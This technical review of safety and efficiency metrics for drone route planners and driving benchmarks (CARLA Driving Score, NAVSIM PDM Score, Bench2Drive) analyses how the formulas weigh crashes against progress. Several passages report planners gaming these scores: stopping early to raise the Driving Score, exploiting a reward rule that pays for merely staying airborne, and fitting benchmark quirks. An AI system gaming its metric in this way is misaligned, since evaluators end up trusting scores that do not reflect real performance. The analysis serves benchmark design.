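| Missions with speeding | 2 | 4 |
| Collision rate as defined above | 6% | 4% |
| Regulatory violation rate as defined above | 2% | 4% |
| Contact only | 1% | 4% |
| All broken rules | 7% | 4% |

Under Gong and Chang's definitions, B has the lower collision rate and A has the lower violation rate. Moving no-fly zones from one metric to the other reverses both rankings. The paper also describes $N_C$ as the number of missions with "collisions or regulatory violations". If those violations include speeding, A and B tie at 8%.

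The definition does not give a collision distance for drones either. The problem's formal statement only requires the distance between two drones to be above zero. A program that applied this literally would treat the drones as points and almost never detect a collision. The reward function sets the minimum safe distance at 5 metres, which would be a far stricter test. Gong and Chang have published their code, so readers can check which distance the reported rates use.

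The landing rate can include missions with an earlier collision, so a drone that hits a building and flies on, as in mission 7 of the ten described earlier, can count in both the landing rate and the collision rate.

The data collection rate covers failed missions as well as successful ones, which avoids the weakness of the rate that Wang and colleagues used for their data-collecting drone. But it counts data collected by a drone that never lands. This is fair if the drone transmits the data during the flight, but not if it stores them on board and crashes.

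Missions with a lot of data also count for more in this rate. With 11 to 15 devices holding 1 to 3 units each, a mission can have 11 to 45 units. A planner that collects all 11 units in a small mission and 27 of 45 in a large one has a data collection rate of 38/56, or 68%. The average of its rates in the two missions is 80%.

The energy consumption rate is an average over missions, so it can improve when a mission fails. If nine missions use 77% of their energy and a tenth crashes after using 7%, the rate is 70% instead of 77%. The rate can also stay below the energy limit of 80% when some missions exceed it. If nine missions use 75% and one uses 95%, the rate is 77%.

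The reward has terms for most of these metrics. Besides the terms described earlier for data, distance to other drones and speeding, it covers distance to buildings and no-fly zones, leaving the area, and landing. SAC, PPO, DDPG and the new planner all trained on this reward, so the overlap gives none of them an advantage over the others. The heuristic and the language-model planner did not train on it, so they lacked its strong incentive to gather data.

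As printed in the first version, the rule gives a step 8 points for collecting data if the amount collected is at least zero, which is always true. Gong and Chang presumably meant "above zero". Otherwise, the drone could earn points just by staying in the air.

### What the planners achieved

On average across all test settings, Gong and Chang's planner collected 99.5% of the data and used 76.95% of its energy. It landed in every mission. They report that it collected 2.9% more data and used 1.9% less energy than the best of the other planners. They give its collision rate as "almost zero" in one place and 0% in another. If any mission contained a collision, the 100% landing rate includes at least one drone that landed after hitting something or entering a no-fly zone.

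The heuristic and the language-model planner avoid collisions and nearly all speeding, but they gather less data. In tests with different numbers of residential zones, the heuristic never broke the speed limit and the language-model planner did so in 0.34% of missions. The heuristic collected only 76.92% of the data, and the language-model planner 74.62%. Flying to the nearest device tends to make the route longer, so both planners often reached the energy limit and had to leave for the landing area before visiting every device.

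Plain SAC gathers more data than these two but collides and speeds more often. PPO and DDPG also collect a relatively large share of the data but have higher collision rates than SAC. SAC+LLM kept a high data collection rate in the tests with residential zones, despite many collisions and speeding violations. Gong and Chang also observed that it often ran out of energy mid-flight. Its data collection rate would be much lower if it excluded data carried by drones that failed to land.

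The new planner has the best average on each of these metrics, but the order of the other planners depends on which metric is reported. The heuristic and the language-model planner do better than the reinforcement learning methods on collision rate and worse on data collection rate.

A table with only energy consumption would make the planners look more alike than they are. A mission may use at most 80% of the energy on board, and the new planner uses 76.95%, which is 96% of its allowance. A planner that used its full allowance every time would have a consumption rate only 3 points higher, even if it collected a quarter less data. The new planner also may not always use the least energy, since Gong and Chang describe its consumption only as competitive in the tests with more no-fly zones.

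### How a simulator estimates energy

A simulated drone has no battery to measure, so its energy use comes from a formula. For a drone with rotors, the standard model gives the power needed at a steady speed $v$ as

$$P(v)=P_0\left(1+\frac{3v^2}{U^2}\right)+P_1\sqrt{\sqrt{1+\frac{v^4}{4v_0^4}}-\frac{v^2}{2v_0^2}}+c\,v^3 .$$

The term with $P_0$ is the power that turns the blades against air resistance. The term with $P_1$ is the power that pushes air downwards to keep the drone up, and $c\,v^3$ is the power that overcomes drag on the body. $U$ is the speed of the blade tips, and $v_0$ is the speed of the air through the rotors when the drone hovers. Plausible values for a 2 kg drone are $P_0=80$ W, $P_1=89$ W, $U=120$ m/s, $v_0=4$ m/s and $c=0.0092$ kg/m.

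| Speed | Power | Energy per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 169 W | – |
| 5 m/s | 144 W | 29 J |
| 10 m/s | 126 W | 13 J |
| 20 m/s | 178 W | 9 J |

Hovering takes more power than flying at 10 m/s, because rotors moving forward get a steady supply of undisturbed air and need less power for the same lift. Obeying a speed limit therefore takes more energy. This drone needs about 5,700 J to cross 200 metres of housing at 5 m/s, but only 2,500 J at 10 m/s. If it hovers for as long as it flies, as in Gong and Chang's missions, the slower crossing also adds 20 seconds of hovering, or about 3,400 J. A planner that exceeds the limit would look better on energy consumption.

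The first version of Gong and Chang's paper uses the same three terms but divides them between the two halves of a time slot. The terms for blade resistance and body drag apply only while the drone flies, and the term for lift applies only while it hovers. A real drone also needs lift while flying and turns its blades while hovering, so the formula omits much of the energy it uses.

Dividing the terms can change which speed appears to use less power. With the values above, the full model gives an average power of 156 W for a slot at 5 m/s and 148 W for a slot at 10 m/s. With the terms divided and the speed set to zero in the hovering half, the averages are 85 W and 90 W, so the slower slot appears to use less power, although the faster one still needs less energy per metre. The printed formula also keeps the drone's speed in the hovering term. If the program uses the flying speed there, the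 faster slot again has the lower average power.

Many models also ignore acceleration. In *Flying over The Uncertain Nature (FORTUNE)*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied ReCogDrive) plan routes for several drones that monitor a city. Their model uses one energy consumption value for hovering and one for each constant speed, and it omits acceleration for simplicity.

This omission matters more when the drone stops often. A 2 kg drone at 10 m/s has 100 J of kinetic energy, which it has to build up again after every stop. For a 2-second slot, half flying and half hovering, the steady-speed model gives 295 J, so leaving out 100 J is a serious error. For a 20-second slot split the same way, the model gives 2,950 J, and 100 J is only about 3% of that.

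Wind is also often left out. The power a drone uses depends on its speed through the air, but the distance it covers depends on its speed over the ground. Against a headwind of 5 m/s, a drone with an airspeed of 10 m/s advances at only 5 m/s, so it needs 25 J per metre instead of 13.

Gong and Chang leave out the energy for radio communication because it is much smaller than the energy for hovering. Their energy metric also excludes computing, although their planner queries a 671-billion-parameter language model whenever an obstacle is near. If the model runs on a ground server, it does not drain the drone's battery, but the operator still has to pay for it. None of the six metrics measures the model's response time, which also affects safety. Two drones heading straight at each other, each flying at 10 m/s, cover the 20-metre detection range in one second.

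### Energy used and energy per unit of data

Suppose planner G uses 50% of its energy and collects 40% of the data, while planner H uses 80% and collects 95%. G is better if a paper reports only the energy used. H is better on energy per unit of data:

$$\text{G: }\frac{0.50}{0.40}=1.25,\qquad \text{H: }\frac{0.80}{0.95}=0.84 .$$

The ratio is more useful than the energy alone if the operator needs all the data, because G would have to fly more missions than H to collect them. The extra missions also increase the risk of a collision. If each mission has a 1% chance of a collision with either planner, G would average 2.5 collisions for every 100 full sets of data and H about 1.1.

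Gong and Chang's planner and the heuristic differ much more by the same ratio than they could by energy consumption rate alone. The planner's averages give a ratio of $0.7695/0.995=0.77$. If the heuristic used its full energy allowance of 80% when it collected 76.92% of the data, its ratio was 1.04, which is about a third more energy for the same amount of data. This comparison is rough because the averages for Gong and Chang's planner also cover other tests.

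A planner that stops early can still score better on energy per unit of data, because the first devices on a route often take the least energy to reach. Suppose planner H could collect 60% of the data and land after using only 40% of its energy. This short mission has a ratio of 0.67, better than the full mission's 0.84, but it leaves 40% of the data uncollected. The full mission collects another 35% of the data and uses another 40% of the energy to do so, a ratio of 1.14 for the additional data. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the data are for. Yield, the inverse of this ratio, has the same weakness.

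A fairer comparison would fix the amount of data collected. For example, a paper could report how much energy each planner needs to collect 90% of the data and land, and how often it fails to do both. G would fail on average, and the short version of H would no longer benefit from stopping early.

### Comparing planners on several goals

No single ratio covers data, energy and safety. Zhu and colleagues penalize noise and risks to the public in the objective for their city-monitoring drones, but a weighted sum like this requires choosing how much of one goal to give up for another. Three other methods avoid making that choice explicitly. To see how they differ, suppose G and H have different collision rates and we add two more planners to the comparison.

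| Planner | Collision rate | Data collected | Energy used | Energy per unit of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.2% | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| H | 3% | 95% | 80% | 0.84 |
| J | 3% | 90% | 85% | 0.94 |
| K | 1% | 70% | 78% | 1.11 |

One planner dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. H dominates J because it collects more data with less energy and has the same collision rate. No planner dominates G, H or K, so these three form the Pareto front. This method assumes only that people agree on whether higher or lower is better for each metric. It is a safe way to rule out J, but it doesn't determine which of the other three is best.

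A larger share of planners also tends to fall on the front as the number of metrics grows. If seven planners were ranked at random on unrelated metrics, an average of 2.6 would be on the front with two metrics and 6.0 with five. Gong and Chang's planner is therefore notable for dominating the others on the averages they report. Wang and colleagues' setting 3 similarly dominated their other two settings on success and collision rates.

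A developer can also draw a front for a single planner by training it with several collision penalties and plotting the collision rate against the data collected each time. Comparing planners by their fronts is more informative than comparing one version of each. If one planner's front is better throughout, the result does not depend on how cautious each developer chose to be. If the fronts cross, the better planner depends on how many collisions the operator would accept.

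A fixed safety limit gives a clearer answer. The developer excludes every planner above the limit and picks the most efficient of the rest. Origane, Hoischen and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Trajectory Optimization and Control for an Underwater Suspended Robotic System*, build such a limit into the planning itself. Their simulated underwater robot hangs from a boat on a cable and carries litter of uncertain weight past an obstacle. The planner minimises the expected control effort subject to

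$$\text{CVaR}_{0.02}(C)\le 0 ,$$

where $C$ is how far the robot intrudes into an obstacle at the worst moment of a run, with a negative value if it always stays outside. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst cases, here the worst 2%. If the constraint holds, fewer than 2% of the cases can involve an intrusion, since otherwise the average over the worst 2% would be above zero. Deep intrusions also raise this average more than slight ones. The guarantee applies to the uncertainty that the planner assumes, so the collision rate still needs testing.

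Origane and colleagues tested the planner in 100 random layouts with 20 variations of the robot's weight and drag in each. They compared its collision rate and energy use with those of three other methods. When weight and drag could differ from the estimates by up to 50%, the planner had a significantly lower collision rate than a method that combines a shortest-path search with a safety filter. The planner used no more energy than any of the three. They set the risk level at 2% throughout, so the results show only one point on the trade-off between energy and safety.

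This study defines "energy" as the squared force of the actuators added up over time, which is not a quantity in joules. By this measure, pushing with 200 newtons for 5 seconds counts as twice as much as pushing with 100 newtons for 10 seconds. The power a propeller needs to hold a vehicle in place grows roughly with the force raised to 1.5, so the harder push would use about 1.4 times the energy. The printed formula for the collision flag also has a reversed sign and, taken literally, would record a collision in any run in which the robot is outside the obstacle at some point.

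Under a fixed limit, reducing collisions further below the limit earns no credit, and no gain in efficiency can justify exceeding it. The choice of limit can therefore decide the result. In the table above, only G meets a maximum collision rate of 0.5%. At 2%, K also qualifies and does better than G on energy per unit of data. At 5%, H does best. The developer should set the limit before seeing the results, ideally from something outside the test, such as a legal requirement or the record of human pilots.

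Strict priority for safety compares collision rates first and uses the other metrics only to break ties. It picks G, and would still do so if H reduced its collision rate to 0.3%. H would then have three collisions per 1,000 missions to G's two, but would collect more than twice as much data. Under this method, no amount of data can make up for even a small increase in collisions. A drone that never takes off would rank first because it never collides, so the method also needs a minimum for the data collected.

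Treating small differences in collision rate as ties softens strict priority, but it can leave no overall winner. Suppose differences of less than 1 percentage point count as ties and the planner that collects more data wins a tie. K then beats G. A new planner L, with a collision rate of 1.8% and 80% of the data, beats K. But G beats L, because their collision rates differ by 1.6 points. Fixed bands, such as below 0.5%, 0.5% to 2% and above 2%, avoid this problem, but they treat 1.9% and 2.1% as different and 0.6% and 1.9% as equal.

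## Single scores that combine safety and progress

A public benchmark has to rank every planner entered. A Pareto front leaves many of them unranked, and a fixed safety limit can disqualify all of them. Most driving benchmarks therefore use a composite score, which combines safety, rule compliance and progress into one number. Developers also want a single number, for example to choose automatically among dozens of saved versions of a planner.

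Every formula that combines safety and progress into a single score determines how much additional progress offsets one more crash. Benchmark developers rarely state this amount, but anyone can calculate it from the formula.

### The Driving Score

The CARLA simulator's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of a route that the car completes, $R_i$, by a penalty for its infractions, and averages the result over $N$ routes:

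$$\text{Driving Score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}} .$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ on route $i$, and $p_j$ is the factor for that type. In the original version, the factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores $80\times0.6\times0.7=33.6$.

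Hitting a pedestrian therefore lowers the score as much as leaving half of the route undriven. Half a route is about 75 metres on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes that are each about 150 metres long, and 6.2 km on CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 km. On either benchmark, running two red lights ($0.7^2=0.49$) lowers the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian.

Because penalties are multiplied, each further infraction also deducts fewer points. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle deducts 40 points, the second 24 and the tenth 0.4.

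### Why stopping early paid

On long routes, this formula can reward a car for giving up. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed why. Suppose a planner commits infractions at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies its score by a factor $I$. If it stops after a fraction $x$ of a route of length $L$, its expected score is approximately

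$$S(x)=100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

Driving further raises $x$ but lowers $I^{xL}$. To find the best stopping point, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{1}{x}+L\ln I=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad x^*=-\frac{1}{L\ln I}.$$

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated $I=0.43$ for their planner, a version of the imitation-learning model TransFuser++, and used a route length of 10.295 km. The formula gives $x^*=0.115$, so the car should stop after about 1.2 km. The stopping distance, $x^*L=-1/\ln I$, does not depend on the length of the route, so the car leaves more of a longer route undriven.

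Stopping early raises the score whenever $x^*$ is below 1, which for this route length means $I<0.907$. If the planner's only fault is hitting vehicles, this threshold corresponds to about two collisions per route. Only a very good planner would score higher by finishing a 10 km route, but almost any planner scores higher by driving on when the route is 150 metres long.

This was tested by setting the target speed to zero after 1.5 km. The table shows the same planner's results on the 20 validation routes with and without this change.

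| | Drives on | Stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 68.53% | 11.47% |
| Average infraction factor | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Driving Score | 0.96 | 5.10 |

Stopping early raised the score more than fivefold, although the planner drove no better. A version trained without data from the test town also scored higher when it stopped early, at 3.73 compared with 1.08 when it drove on. On CARLA's public leaderboard, none of the entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed more than 18.1% of the route on average. They conclude that all good entries stopped early, explicitly or implicitly, though low route completion could also mean that cars got stuck.

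The incentive to stop early conflicts with the leaderboard's purpose of comparing how well planners drive, because a planner that stops after 1.5 km provides no evidence about the remaining 9 km. One could still defend the incentive on safety grounds, since at $I=0.43$ a planner whose only fault is hitting vehicles hits one about every 600 metres, and such a car should not be on the road.

### Two repairs

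Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised Driving Score that penalises the frequency of infractions instead of their number. It multiplies route completion by the factor per kilometre:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(x)=100\,x\,I .$$

At a constant infraction rate, this score rises in proportion to the distance driven. It also rises for every planner, so the researchers made the penalties harsher to keep scores in the familiar range. They multiplied each factor by 0.2, which lowers the pedestrian factor from 0.5 to 0.1. With these factors, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) lists a normalised score of 4.94 for the version of TransFuser++ that drives on. The averages that Zimmerlin and colleagues report for the version that stops early imply a score of about 2.

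The organisers of the CARLA leaderboard chose a different repair. Version 2.1 replaces the product of factors with

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $c_j$ is a severity coefficient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety2Drive*, a benchmark of driving situations taken from safety regulations, list the coefficients. The table compares the old and new penalties.

| Infraction | Coefficient | One infraction, old | One infraction, new | Ten infractions, old | Ten infractions, new |
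|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.013 | 0.14 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.028 | 0.20 |

The first infraction costs almost the same as before, but the tenth no longer reduces the score to nearly nothing. If a planner accumulates $s$ weighted infractions per kilometre, its expected score is approximately

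$$S_{2.1}(x)=\frac{100\,x}{1+s\,x\,L},\qquad \frac{dS_{2.1}}{dx}=\frac{100}{(1+s\,x\,L)^2}>0 .$$

The derivative is always positive, so driving further raises the score when the infraction rate is constant. The next table applies the three formulas to a planner with $I=0.43$ whose only infractions are collisions with vehicles. It has about 1.65 collisions per kilometre, so $s=1.16$. The normalised scores use the original factors.

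| Distance driven | Original score | Normalised score | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 km | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 km | 2.3 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 km | 0.7 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| 10.3 km (whole route) | 0.02 | 43.0 | 7.7 |

Under version 2.1, completing the second half of the route raises this planner's score by only about half a point, while its expected number of collisions rises from about 8 to 17. When a planner completes a route with many infractions, its score is close to 100 divided by the weighted number of infractions, so the main way to improve the score is to crash less often.

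Neither repair removes the incentive to stop before a likely infraction. Suppose a car has driven 9 km of a 10 km route without an infraction and will hit a vehicle in the last kilometre. Under version 2.1, it scores 90 if it stops and 59 if it drives on. The normalised score for driving on is 95 with the original factors but 81 with the harsher ones, so stopping would again be better with the harsher factors. Stopping before a crash is also sensible in real traffic if the car recognises the danger, but a developer who knows the test routes could get the same score by programming the car to stop at a chosen point.

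A planner with a lower collision rate can still get a lower Driving Score under version 2.1. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, two TransFuser++ models received a warning signal for collisions. The model trained from scratch had 1.583 collisions per kilometre, completed 46.41% of the routes and had a Driving Score of 4.881. The fine-tuned model had 1.609 collisions per kilometre and completed only 41.89%, but scored 5.069. The paper attributes this to other infractions, because the model trained from scratch had a lower average infraction factor, 0.199 against 0.217. But the factor counts infractions per route, so it also falls when a car drives further. Driving 11% further at the same infraction rate would lower it from 0.217 to about 0.200. The infraction factor alone is therefore weak evidence that the model trained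 from scratch breaks the rules more often.

In the short situations of *Safety2Drive*, a planner can have the highest average Driving Score even if it completes very little of the route in some of them. LMDrive, which uses a language model, had the highest average score of four planners and the lowest route completion. It committed no infractions, but it completed only 2% of the route when a pedestrian stepped out and when another car cut in. In the pedestrian situation, UniAD completed the whole route with a penalty multiplier of 0.65 and scored 65, while LMDrive scored 2. LMDrive's lead came from other situations, in which it made no mistakes and the other planners did.

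The published averages for LMDrive do not match its individual results, which give a Driving Score of 68.3 instead of 63.8, but the ranking is unaffected. Li and colleagues also print the version 2.1 formula, but no combination of its coefficients gives a penalty of 0.65. Because 0.65 is the old factor for hitting a static object, they probably scored at least some of the runs with the old rules.

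### The PDM Score

The PDM Score of the NAVSIM benchmark rates a planned trajectory over a 4-second scene. If NC is the score for at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the road, TTC for time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort, then

$$\text{PDM Score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

All five subscores lie between 0 and 1. If the car hits a vehicle or pedestrian, or a corner of the car leaves the road, the score for the whole scene is 0. Progress is the distance the planner covers divided by the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, could safely cover in the same scene. Progress scores therefore depend on PDM-Closed's code. When Dauner and colleagues corrected how PDM-Closed selects its trajectory, the reference distance changed for every planner being scored.

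Suppose planner A gets full marks in 99 of 100 scenes and crashes in the other. Planner B never crashes and gets full marks for everything except progress, where it is 10% short in every scene. On a scale from 0 to 100, their scores are

$$\text{A: }99.0,\qquad \text{B: }100\times\frac{5+5\times0.9+2}{12}=95.8 .$$

A scores clearly higher. It could crash in four of 100 scenes and still score higher, because 10% of progress offsets 4.2 crashes per 100 scenes. The 100 scenes total less than seven minutes of driving. No operator would accept such a trade, even though the scenes are harder than ordinary driving and the crash rate would not carry over to the road.

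The human drivers are in a similar position to B. In NAVSIM's training scenes, they have no at-fault collisions and never leave the road, but they make only 88% of the possible progress and score 94.9. A planner that crashed in 5% of scenes and got full marks in the rest could score 95.0. These figures overstate the humans' safety, because the benchmark's developers had removed scenes in which the human scored below 80. Errors in the data often caused those low scores.

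The formula can also give a score of $7/12$, or 58, to a car that stays at rest in a scene where it could have moved, because the car can keep full marks for everything but progress. Its Driving Score would be 0, because that metric multiplies by progress instead of adding it. NAVSIM limits such easy points by leaving out scenes in which a planner that simply keeps its speed and direction scores above 80. This planner averages 78.7 in the unfiltered recordings and 22.4 in the filtered training set.

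Published planners show the same trade-off between safety and progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compiles results for eight of them, including these three.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
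| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 |

SafeDrive has the best result in all three safety columns but the lowest PDM Score. It loses 0.5 points for at-fault collisions, while DriveSuprim loses 1.4. DriveSuprim more than makes up for this by scoring 7 points higher on progress.

The extended PDM Score of NAVSIM v2 adds driving direction and traffic lights to the factors that can set a scene's score to zero. In its weighted average, time to collision and progress each keep a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2. The weights now sum to 16, so 10% less progress lowers the score by 3.1 points instead of 4.2, and planner B would score 96.9, still below A. The new score also removes the penalty for breaking some rules when the human driver broke them too.

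NAVSIM v2 multiplies the scores from its two stages to get the final score, so 90% in each gives 81%. This is one reason extended scores are much lower than those of the first version.

### Slow drivers and flawless runs on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive also uses the Driving Score, which researchers calculate under two protocols. The CARLA protocol multiplies the score by 0.7 whenever the car is too slow for the surrounding traffic. Bench2Drive's own protocol reports speed separately as "efficiency" and allows more time per route. Wang and colleagues list results under both protocols, and Zimmerlin and colleagues list results under Bench2Drive's own.

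| Planner | Slow driving lowers the score | Slow driving reported separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |

Hydra-NeXt gains 8 points from the change of protocol alone. ThinkTwice gains almost 23 and overtakes Hydra-MDP, and UniAD overtakes VAD. Slow driving probably explains much of these changes, though the longer time limit may also contribute. Which protocol is better depends on whether slow driving is dangerous or only inconvenient. Driving at half the speed of motorway traffic is dangerous, but driving very slowly past a school may be appropriate.

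The protocols are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's modest Driving Score of 66.77 to penalties for slow driving, but that score comes from the protocol without those penalties. Slowness is also an unconvincing explanation because the planners Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM but scored higher on Bench2Drive.

The Driving Score can also reflect steering that the planner did not do. Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes overrides the planner's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) switched off this override and reran two planners on 10 routes. UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. They also tested a car that ignores its cameras, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the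 route point. It scored 48.57, within 5 points of both planners under the standard settings. Ten routes is a small sample, but both tests used the same routes, so the choice of routes is unlikely to explain such a large drop for UniAD.

Bench2Drive reports comfort separately, and its comfort metric has a flaw that would distort any composite score that included it. The metric is the share of one-second segments in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits, so a stationary car passes every segment. Across eight planners, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and time spent stationary. When they corrected errors in the code and scored comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

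Bench2Drive's success rate is stricter than the Driving Score. It counts a route only if the car completes it without an infraction, so a route with one scraped cone fails just as one with five crashes does. The two metrics can therefore favour different planners. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested four planners, including two versions of their own planner, BF++, on 211 simulated routes through roadworks in clear weather, fog and storms.

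| Planner | Driving Score | Success rate | Route completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ with camera and lidar | 64.4 | 34.3% | 87.0% | 47 |
| BF++ with camera | 63.0 | 31.3% | 87.3% | 45 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 37.4% | 74.0% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 1.5% | 50.2% | about 244 |

BF++ with camera and lidar (a laser scanner) has the highest Driving Score, SimLingo has the highest success rate, and BF++ with only a camera has the fewest collisions. The first two columns show that SimLingo has more flawless runs than BF++ with both sensors but scores lower on its other routes. A flawless route scores 100, so SimLingo's successes contribute 37.4 points to its average and its other routes contribute 21.9. Those other routes averaged 35 points each, compared with 46 for BF++ with both sensors.

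An operator whose staff must deal with every incident might prefer SimLingo, while one worried about crashes would choose either version of BF++. The lead on Driving Score is uncertain. When Sahu and colleagues resampled the road layouts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between BF++ with both sensors and SimLingo ran from −2.9 to +13.0 points. BF++ also had a hand-written speed controller that braked for obstacles, while SimLingo kept its own controller, so some of the difference in collisions may come from the controller and not from the learned planner.

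### Training on the score

If a benchmark ranks planners by one formula, developers have a reason to train on that formula. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, uses a reward close to the Driving Score. It earns reward for completing the route, and an infraction either ends the run or multiplies the reward by a factor below one. Gerstenecker and colleagues compare CaRL with their own planner, PlanT 2.0, which imitates a rule-based expert. All three planners in the table receive the true positions of other road users instead of camera images and drive routes about 1.5 km long.

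| Planner | Driving Score | Route completed | Pedestrian collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 64 | 82% | 0.01 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 74.7 | 98.8% | 0.03 |
| Rule-based expert | 73 | 100% | 0.00 |

CaRL was trained on a near copy of the Driving Score but did not get the highest score here. It has fewer pedestrian collisions than PlanT 2.0 but completes less of the route, and the Driving Score gives more weight to the difference in route completion. PlanT 2.0 scores slightly higher than the expert it learned from, although the expert completes every route and hits no pedestrians. The pedestrian figures are based on few collisions. If they are rates per kilometre, as is usual in CARLA, they amount to about 0.5 collisions for CaRL and 1.6 for PlanT 2.0 in one pass over the 36 routes.

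CaRL and PlanT 2.0 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of training on a score. Comparing one planner before and after such training is more informative. Training on the PDM Score raised ReCogDrive's result, but the planner then complied less with the direction of traffic. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), by the researchers who found the faults in Bench2Drive's comfort metric, describes a less direct case. Its method, CLAP-AD, trains a planner to predict how safe each of several speeds would be. On NAVSIM v2, this training uses only the distance to other road users, a criterion close to the benchmark's own collision score.

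CLAP-AD raised the extended PDM Score of an existing planner, LTFv6, from 31.9 to 38.0. In the second stage, the results changed as follows.

| Second-stage result | LTFv6 | With CLAP-AD |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 79.9 | 90.3 |
| Time to collision | 76.1 | 87.7 |
| On the road | 75.6 | 79.1 |
| Progress | 89.6 | 78.8 |
| Extended comfort | 66.7 | 51.6 |

The gain in time to collision and the loss of progress nearly cancel out because both have a weight of 5, so the higher score comes mainly from the factors that can set a scene's score to zero. The planner now loses half as many points for collisions and makes about a tenth less progress, which most passengers would probably accept. Training this planner on something close to the score seems to have made its driving safer in the test, but also made trips slower and less comfortable.

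Results in CARLA are less clear. With CLAP-AD, the Driving Score on Bench2Drive rose from 45.81 to 74.29 for UniAD and from 42.35 to 75.04 for VAD, but it fell from 94.70 to 92.30 for a stronger planner, TFv6, which handled traffic signs better but emergency braking worse. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues used the safety criteria in UniAD's original planning module, the score on 10 routes fell from 45.12 to 40.50. With their new module, it rose to 59.44, so the criteria alone don't explain the improvement. The researchers call the evidence from other planners "mixed at best", noting that SparseDriveV2 achieved its best closed-loop results by imitation alone.

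The value of training on a score also depends on which of its thresholds the planner learns. CLOVER adds training examples where the PDM Score drops sharply. Learning from a drop at the edge of the road is useful outside the benchmark, but a planner trained on examples around the 0.9-second limit for time to collision may only learn to stay just above that limit. Reporting the distribution of margins above the limit before and after training could show whether this happens.

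A planner can also adapt to a benchmark without training on its scoring formula. PlanT 2.0's normalised Driving Score on the official validation routes was 28.6 when its training data included the test town and 13.4 when it did not. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its way. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign in the lane, it failed to react. The planner had learned how to respond to CARLA's cones, which is enough for a high score because the benchmark always presents construction sites in much the same way.

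### The case for composite scores

Readers who compare planners on separate safety and progress metrics still have to weigh one against the other. A reader who prefers DriveSuprim to SafeDrive has decided that 7 points of progress outweigh the extra collisions. A combined score makes this judgement explicit and applies it equally to every planner. It also keeps planners from ranking highly by excelling on one metric and neglecting another, as a static planner does when it avoids collisions by never moving. Among the eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared, the PDM Score agreed better with the ranking by closed-loop Driving Score than any of its components did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 against 0.83 for progress and 0.45 for collisions.

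These arguments support having a composite score, but not any particular weights. The PDM Score never deducts more than the value of one scene, so the worst crash costs as much as 4 seconds of perfect driving. A benchmark could test how much this matters by giving scenes with an at-fault collision a score of $-k$ instead of 0. If we treat the points lost for collisions as the share of such scenes, SafeDrive overtakes DriveSuprim when

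$$91.6-0.5k>93.5-1.4k,$$

which means $k>2.1$. Anyone who thinks that avoiding a crash is worth more than about three perfect 4-second scenes should therefore prefer SafeDrive. Reporting this break-even value next to the ranking would take one line and let readers apply their own exchange rate.

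## Recorded and reacting traffic

NAVSIM's PDM Score rates a single 4-second plan against recorded traffic, whereas CARLA's Driving Score rates a drive in which the car carries out one plan after another among simulated vehicles that respond to it. Both kinds of test produce a collision rate, but a planner can have a low rate in one and a high rate in the other.

### One metric in three settings

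Open-loop tests, such as those on nuScenes, check whether each plan overlaps the recorded positions of other road users, then put the ego vehicle back where the human driver had it.

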